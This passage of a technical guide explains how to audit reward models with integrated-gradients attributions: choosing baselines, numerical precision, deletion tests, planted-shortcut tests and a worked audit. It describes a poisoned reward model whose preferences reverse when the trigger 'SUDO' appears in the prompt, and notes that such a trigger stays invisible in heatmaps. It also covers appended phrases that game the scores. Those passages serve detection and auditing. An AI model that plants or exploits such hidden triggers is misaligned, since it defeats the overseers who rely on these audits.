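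5. **Check the numerical precision.** BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can't represent anything between 2.391 and 2.406, so a reward score of 2.4 is already slightly off. With 500 steps from a zero filler, neighboring points near the response differ by 0.2%, less than BF16 can reliably distinguish, and some steps end up using identical embeddings. FP16, another 16-bit format, is finer but overflows more easily, and one of Achara and colleagues' Llama runs produced infinite or undefined values in it. Running the model in 32-bit precision avoids these problems but needs about 32 gigabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.
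6. **Group tokens into phrases or sentences.** Attributions add up, so a sentence's attribution is the sum over its tokens. If 200 tokens form 12 sentences, the average share rises from 0.0075 to 0.125 points. Independent errors in the tokens partly cancel within a sentence, but errors that all point the same way, as in the sigmoid example, don't.

Placing steps according to the plot can save a lot of computation. In the 200-token example, ten midpoint steps over the first tenth of the path and ten over the rest give a total of 1.00, compared with 0.13 for 20 evenly spaced steps. Uneven spacing requires weighting each contribution by the width of its step.

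### When one gradient is enough

*Grad2Reward* does not use a path. It prompts a language model to judge whether a response meets a criterion, computes the gradient $g_t$ of the log-probability of the verdict, and scores each token by $g_t^{\top}e_t$, the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding. A softmax turns these scores into shares of the response's reward. The paper justifies the scores with a first-order approximation to the change in log-probability between a text of zero embeddings and the actual text.

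The product $g_t^{\top}e_t$ is a linear approximation of how much the log-probability changes when the token's embedding moves from zero to its actual value, and it is crude over such a distance. It measures the rate at which the log-probability changes as the embedding gets longer without changing direction. Root-mean-square normalization removes most of the effect of length in the first block, so the product may reflect little of what the token means. The log-probability also saturates when the judge is almost certain of its verdict. Its gradient is then close to zero, and the softmax spreads the reward almost evenly.

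Even so, the method worked in training. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as both the trained model and the judge, *Grad2Reward* scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while training with one reward per response scored 39.5. Replacing the product with the norm of the gradient lowered the score to 38.7 or 38.0, depending on the norm. (The ablation lists 32.2 for ordinary training, but that is the untrained model's score in the main results.) So discarding the sign and the embedding removed the benefit on this benchmark, though a norm did slightly better than the product on one of the other three. The experiments didn't include IG, so they don't show whether more steps would help.

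A single gradient can also be good enough for ranking whole passages. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, measured how strongly each step of a mathematical solution influenced later steps, using the norm of one gradient per later step. They then removed steps, least influential first, as long as the model still reached the right answer. In nine of ten combinations of model and dataset, this left fewer steps than removing them in random order, though the difference was small (1.7 to 4.0 percentage points).

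One gradient is therefore a sensible choice for scoring thousands of responses during a training run, or when a reviewer wants a rough ranking to decide which passages to rewrite and rescore. It also works when the path is short and nearly straight, as it may be between two responses that differ by one similar word. A reviewer can test this by comparing the sum of the single-gradient attributions with the true score difference. In the two-token example, the sum is 4 and the true difference is 2, so one gradient isn't enough. Full IG is worth the extra passes for a heatmap whose signs and point values someone will quote.

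### A small gap can accompany the wrong baseline

With enough steps, the completeness gap shrinks toward zero for any baseline, including a meaningless one. The gap measures how closely the attributions sum to the difference in score between the two endpoints used, and Achara and colleagues show how those endpoints can differ from the ones a reviewer intended.

The researchers compared medical questions that included a decisive test result with versions that left it out. To make the two texts equally long, they aligned the shorter one with the longer, filled the gaps with padding, and used the longer text's attention mask and positions. In one case, adding the test result lowered the credal width by 0.479 when the model processed both texts normally, but relative to the aligned baseline the width rose by 0.003. The IG attributions summed to that rise with an error of about 0.00001, so they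 met the completeness check almost exactly but explained almost none of the effect under study. In the other three cases, alignment shifted the difference in width between the two texts by 0.20 to 0.54.

A rejected-response baseline with fillers in its gaps carries the same risk, and adding steps can't remove it. The two extra forward passes recommended earlier for aligned pairs should therefore be run before any gradients are computed.

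## Testing whether the attributions show what the reward model uses

If the baseline shares a feature that raises the response's score, the heatmap can leave that feature out. Its effect cancels when the baseline's score is subtracted from the response's score, and using more integration steps does not recover it.

### What each baseline misses

Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 points for every token, whatever the token is, so a 200-token response gets 1.0 point for length. A filler baseline of 200 tokens gets the same point, so it cancels out of the attributions. If the baseline is an empty response, the total includes the point, but the heatmap shows it as 0.005 per token added to any credit for content. A rejected response of 150 tokens gets 0.75 points for length, so length accounts for 0.25 of the margin. But alignment adds 50 fillers to the shorter response. If the model counts fillers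 as tokens, the 0.25 is missing from the attributions and becomes part of the difference between the real margin and the aligned one.

Similar reasoning gives the other rows of this table:

| Feature | Filler baseline | Empty-response baseline | Rejected-response baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Invisible, because the filler is equally long | Part of the total, but spread thinly over all tokens | Mostly invisible, because alignment makes the texts equally long |
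| Formatting, such as bullet points | Visible on the list markers, though the words in the list may share the credit | Part of the total, mixed with length and content | Zero if both responses have the same list; scattered if only one does, because a list disturbs the alignment |
| Flattery | Visible if it is a phrase, faint if it is a tone | Visible, but an opening phrase also gets credit for being the first content | Zero if both responses have the phrase, visible if only one does |
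| Trigger phrase in the response | Visible, with the credit split among its words | Visible, but left-to-right scoring may credit only the word that completes it | Zero if both responses have the phrase, visible if only one does |
| Trigger phrase in the prompt | Zero, because the prompt stays fixed | Zero, for the same reason | Zero, for the same reason |

The last row describes a known attack. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) includes tests on a poisoned reward model, in which 10% of the training examples trained the model to reverse its preferences when the word "SUDO" appears in the prompt. Suppose the margin is 1.0 without the word and −1.0 with it. If the prompt stays fixed, "SUDO" gets zero and the −1.0 is divided among the response tokens, so the heatmap shows ordinary words as the cause. If a reviewer explains the margin and replaces only "SUDO" in both texts, the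 word gets the whole change of −2.0. Someone who doesn't already suspect a particular word has to vary the entire prompt.

### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

The strongest test uses a model whose reasons the tester already knows. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built such models by planting shortcuts in the training data of text classifiers. They inserted invented tokens into sampled texts, let those tokens decide the label, and added the results to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

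- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens decide the label only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

For the two harder rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that its presence alone would not reveal the label.

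Two checks show that the model uses the shortcut. On texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained on the enlarged data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data had chance accuracy of 50%, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label, and the shortcut tokens should rank first in the attributions. Precision is the share of shortcut tokens that appear in the top one or two places, depending on how many tokens the shortcut involves.

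Bastings and colleagues list eight IG configurations, which combine a logit or probability as the output, a zero or mask baseline, and 100 or 1,000 steps. Their results also include a padding baseline. The table gives precision for BERT with 1,000 steps on short movie reviews (SST2), long movie reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments (Toxicity).

| Method | SST2, single token | SST2, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | Toxicity, single token |
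|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, logit, zero | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| IG, logit, mask | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| IG, logit, padding | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| IG, probability, zero | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| IG, probability, mask | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| IG, probability, padding | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Norm of a single gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

IG found IMDB's single-token shortcut in 99% of texts with one configuration and 21% with another. On SST2, padding was the best baseline for finding the single token but the worst for finding the ordered pair. Using ten times as many steps changed BERT's precision by at most 0.13, and made no difference when the output was a logit.

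IG from zero had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Normalization could explain this. Suppose everything that enters BERT's first normalization layer shrinks in proportion along the path. The layer cancels the change in size, so for any $\alpha$ above zero

$$f(\alpha E)=f(E),\qquad \nabla f(\alpha E)=\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\nabla f(E).$$

Every step then ranks the tokens in the same order, so extra steps don't change the ranking. Bastings and colleagues did not test this explanation. Llama-type models shouldn't behave exactly this way, because they also pass the unnormalized embedding to later blocks.

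The gradient norm worked well only on BERT. On an LSTM, an older type of network, the norm's precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine combinations, while IG on the logit scored between 0.67 and 1.00 in all nine. Even on BERT, the norm is unsigned, so it doesn't show whether a shortcut raises or lowers the model's output. All these figures come from a single training run per model.

### Weaker shortcuts and reward models

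Real biases are rarely as simple as an invented token that always determines the label. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted subtler shortcuts, including synonyms, register and the style of a particular author. For shortcuts based on particular words, the SHAP values of the shortcut tokens fell as their link to the label weakened, which is what should happen with a good attribution.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) studied actors' names in movie reviews using GPT-2, a decoder model that makes its prediction from the last token, as a reward model does. They linked one actor to positive reviews and another to negative ones in 0.3% of the training set. Putting the second actor's name into positive reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. When the links appeared in 1% of the training set, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name.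 Even a link that held only 80% of the time, in 0.1% of the data, lowered accuracy by 4 points. A few attention heads in late layers caused much of the effect by detecting the name and pushing the prediction toward a label.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* has the closest test on reward models. Besides using the "SUDO" trigger, it appended phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to worse responses and warnings to better ones. Its token scores come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into more separable features. In the examples shown, the scores highlighted the trigger and the added phrases but were spread out for paraphrases. This is weak evidence that the method could discover an unknown shortcut, because its developers had chosen or weighted the features using examples of the same manipulations.

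None of these studies ran IG on a reward model with a planted shortcut, but the protocol is easy to adapt. A developer adds preference pairs, inserts an invented token into one randomly selected response in each, and labels that response as chosen. A model trained with these pairs should get nearly all such pairs right, while a model trained without them should get about half right. If so, IG should rank the token first, with a positive sign. Planting a "good" token in one response and a "bad" token in the other would be a mistake because the loss depends only on the margin between the two scores. The model could reward the good token, penalize the bad one, or do both, so the correct attributions would be unknown.

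### Deletion tests and matching replacements

Training a model with a shortcut tests the attribution method but doesn't show whether the heatmap of a particular response is accurate. The usual way to check a particular heatmap is a deletion test, like the token-replacement test in *Jacobian Scopes*. For long inputs, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) divides the ranked tokens into at most 20 groups and removes one group after another, which takes at most 21 forward passes. It leaves the chat-template tokens in place.

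*Tracing the Evidence* ranks tokens by the absolute value of their attribution. For a reward score, it is better to run the removal test twice, once removing the most positive tokens first, which should make the score fall quickly, and once removing the most negative first, which should make it rise. Ranking by absolute value mixes positive and negative tokens, so their effects on the score can cancel.

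"Removing" a token has to mean the same thing in the test as in the baseline:

| Baseline | Matching replacement |
|---|---|
| Filler | The same filler embedding in the same position |
| Empty response, faded in through the attention mask | No position may attend to the token |
| Empty response, built up from prefixes | Cut tokens from the end, keeping the end-of-turn marker |
| Rejected response | The aligned token from the rejected response |

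*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses the attention mask in this way because deleting tokens outright would shift the others and might change how the text splits into tokens. A matched test also includes a check, because once every varied token is removed, the text is the baseline and must have the same score.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the matching idea by fixing the replacement before computing any attribution. It replaces the context tokens of interest with end-of-sequence tokens, measures the change in the log-probability of a language model's response, and divides exactly that change among the replaced tokens. It runs the model on the original and altered texts and works backward, using the slope between each activation's two values instead of the derivative at one of them. When two changing quantities are multiplied, it splits their joint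 effect equally. In the earlier two-token example, these rules give 3 and −1, the same as IG. The end-of-sequence token would be a risky replacement for a reward model, because Wu and colleagues got their worst results with an end-of-turn token.

### How much a mismatch matters: FlyHack

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) warns that deletion results depend on what replaces the deleted part and are comparable only when the replacement is the same. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much the replacement matters in a network that models the fruit fly's visual system. The network has only 604 classes of connection, so Dhawan could replace each class separately and record the effect on the network's motion output. The replacement was zero, the connection's average signal on other stimuli, or its signal from a different type of stimulus.

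The table shows how well IG's attributions predicted these effects for an ordinary moving pattern and for one whose contrast keeps inverting. The values are rank correlations averaged over ten trained models.

| Absence in IG | Replacement in the test | Ordinary pattern | Inverting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 |
| Zero | Average signal | 0.122 | 0.007 |
| Average signal | Average signal | 0.565 | 0.385 |
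| Zero | Other stimulus | 0.218 | −0.061 |
| Other stimulus | Other stimulus | 0.638 | 0.118 |

Attributions that predicted the effects of zeroing connections fairly well therefore gave almost no information about the ranking under other replacements. The most important connections were easier to find. In every row, the probability that IG ranked one of the 20 most important connections above one of the others was at least 0.918, but only about half of IG's top 20 were among the 20 most important.

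A matched single-gradient estimate did better than matched IG, scoring 0.884 against 0.860 for the average signal. One likely reason is that, even with a matching replacement, IG's path changes all connections together while the test changes one at a time. The same mismatch affected the second token in the two-token example.

These results concern connections in a vision model, so the correlations are only weak evidence about tokens and reward scores. Still, they suggest that the top of a ranking is more reliable than the exact sizes of the attributions, and that an attribution from a padding baseline shouldn't be expected to predict how the score changes when a writer deletes a sentence.

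### The circularity, and a partial remedy

If the replacement must match the baseline, the test shares the baseline's flaws. Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.1 points for every padding token because long runs of them look like broken text. IG with a padding baseline then gives every response token an extra 0.1. In a deletion test with padding, replacing any token lowers the score by an extra 0.1. The two results agree perfectly, although the extra 0.1 comes from the padding penalty rather than the response.

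Repeating the test with several replacements can expose this. Vocabulary-mean embeddings or a blocked attention mask wouldn't trigger the padding penalty, so the score would fall less. Dhawan applies a similar idea to connections, keeping only those in the top 20 under all three replacements. On average, 6.6 of the 20 remained for the ordinary pattern and 5.3 for the inverting one. For text, the tokens worth reporting are those that stay near the top under every replacement. The replacements should also differ in kind, because padding and zero embeddings are both unfamiliar inputs and could mislead in the same way.

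Each curve also needs to be compared with one from a random ranking. If removing 20 random tokens lowers the score by 0.9 and removing the top 20 lowers it by 1.0, most of the drop comes from damaging the text. Sarpong and Commey describe one way to control for this, which is to retrain the model on texts without the top-ranked tokens. Retraining takes too much compute for routine audits, because each combination of attribution method and proportion of tokens removed needs a new reward model.

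Another check, which takes much less compute, is to replace the model's weights with random values and recompute the attributions. If the heatmap barely changes, it isn't explaining the trained model. For a reward model, randomizing the scalar head alone is a reasonable start. Passing this check doesn't show that the attributions are right.

### A worked audit of one response

The audit below uses invented attributions for the earlier response that scores 2.4, which answers a question about the benefits of exercise. The rejected response has the same number of tokens, lines up with it without gaps, and has the same bullet points and closing. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same units and have small numerical errors before treating any difference as a disagreement. Every column here explains the raw score using the same six parts. The empty-response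 column comes from adding one part at a time, from left to right.

| Part of the response | Filler | Empty response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering opening | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Direct answer | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Bullet points with health facts | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 (same text) |
| Caveat about injuries | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Advice to see a doctor | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Closing offer of help | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 (same text) |
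| **Total** | **1.5** | **3.5** | **0.8** |

The filler and empty-response columns have a rank correlation of 0.94. Comparisons with the rejected-response column should leave out the two identical parts, because they get zero attribution however important they are. On the remaining four parts, the rejected-response column has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the filler column and 0.6 with the empty-response column. One in six random orderings of four parts would reach at least 0.8, so this is weak evidence that the columns agree. The opening and the direct answer rank in the top two in all three columns.

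The advice to see a doctor has a positive attribution against the filler and the empty response but a negative one against the rejected response. Both can be correct, because the advice can be better than nothing but worse than the rejected response's version. The closing offer's attribution changes from −0.1 to 0.2, and both figures are small. If its sign also changes with a second filler, the report should say that the closing offer's effect is unclear.

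The reviewer now edits the text itself and rescores it. Each edit tests a specific claim without using a blended embedding.

| Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flattering opening | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Replace the opening with a neutral sentence of the same length | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Put the opening in place of the rejected response's first sentence | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Use the rejected response's advice about doctors | 2.4 | 2.6 |
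| Remove the closing offer | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Turn the bullet points into ordinary sentences | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Add a paragraph that repeats the health facts | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The opening adds about half a point to the score of both responses, and the neutral sentence shows that its length isn't the reason. The doctor edit supports the negative sign in the last column of attributions. The repeated paragraph raises the score by 0.4 without adding information, which suggests that length itself raises the score, an effect none of the three heatmaps could isolate. When an edit and a heatmap show different effects for the same change, the edit is the better guide, as Nadaf's patching results also suggest.

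These edits cover only one response. Before claiming that the reward model favors flattery in general, the reviewer should add and remove similar openings across perhaps 50 prompts and report the average change in score and its spread. If a language model does the rewriting, comparing two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do, helps cancel the unintended changes it makes.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers attribution methods in general. For IG on a reward model, a report should include:

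1. The model version, chat template and numerical precision, and the token position where the head reads the score.
2. The output explained (raw score, margin or probability) and which tokens could vary.
3. The exact baseline, with its score and the input's score. For a rejected response, this includes the full text, the alignment and the score with any fillers in place.
4. The path, the number and placement of steps, and the completeness gap.
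5. The units (tokens, phrases or sentences), whether the values are signed, how the colors scale, and the separate sums of positive and negative attributions.
6. Results from at least one other baseline, with the rank agreement and every part whose sign changed.
7. Deletion results for each replacement, next to those for a random ranking, and the outcome of the random-weights check.
8. The wording of every edit, the scores before and after it, and the number of prompts tested.
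9. The features that the chosen baseline could not reveal, such as length for a filler or shared phrases for a rejected response.
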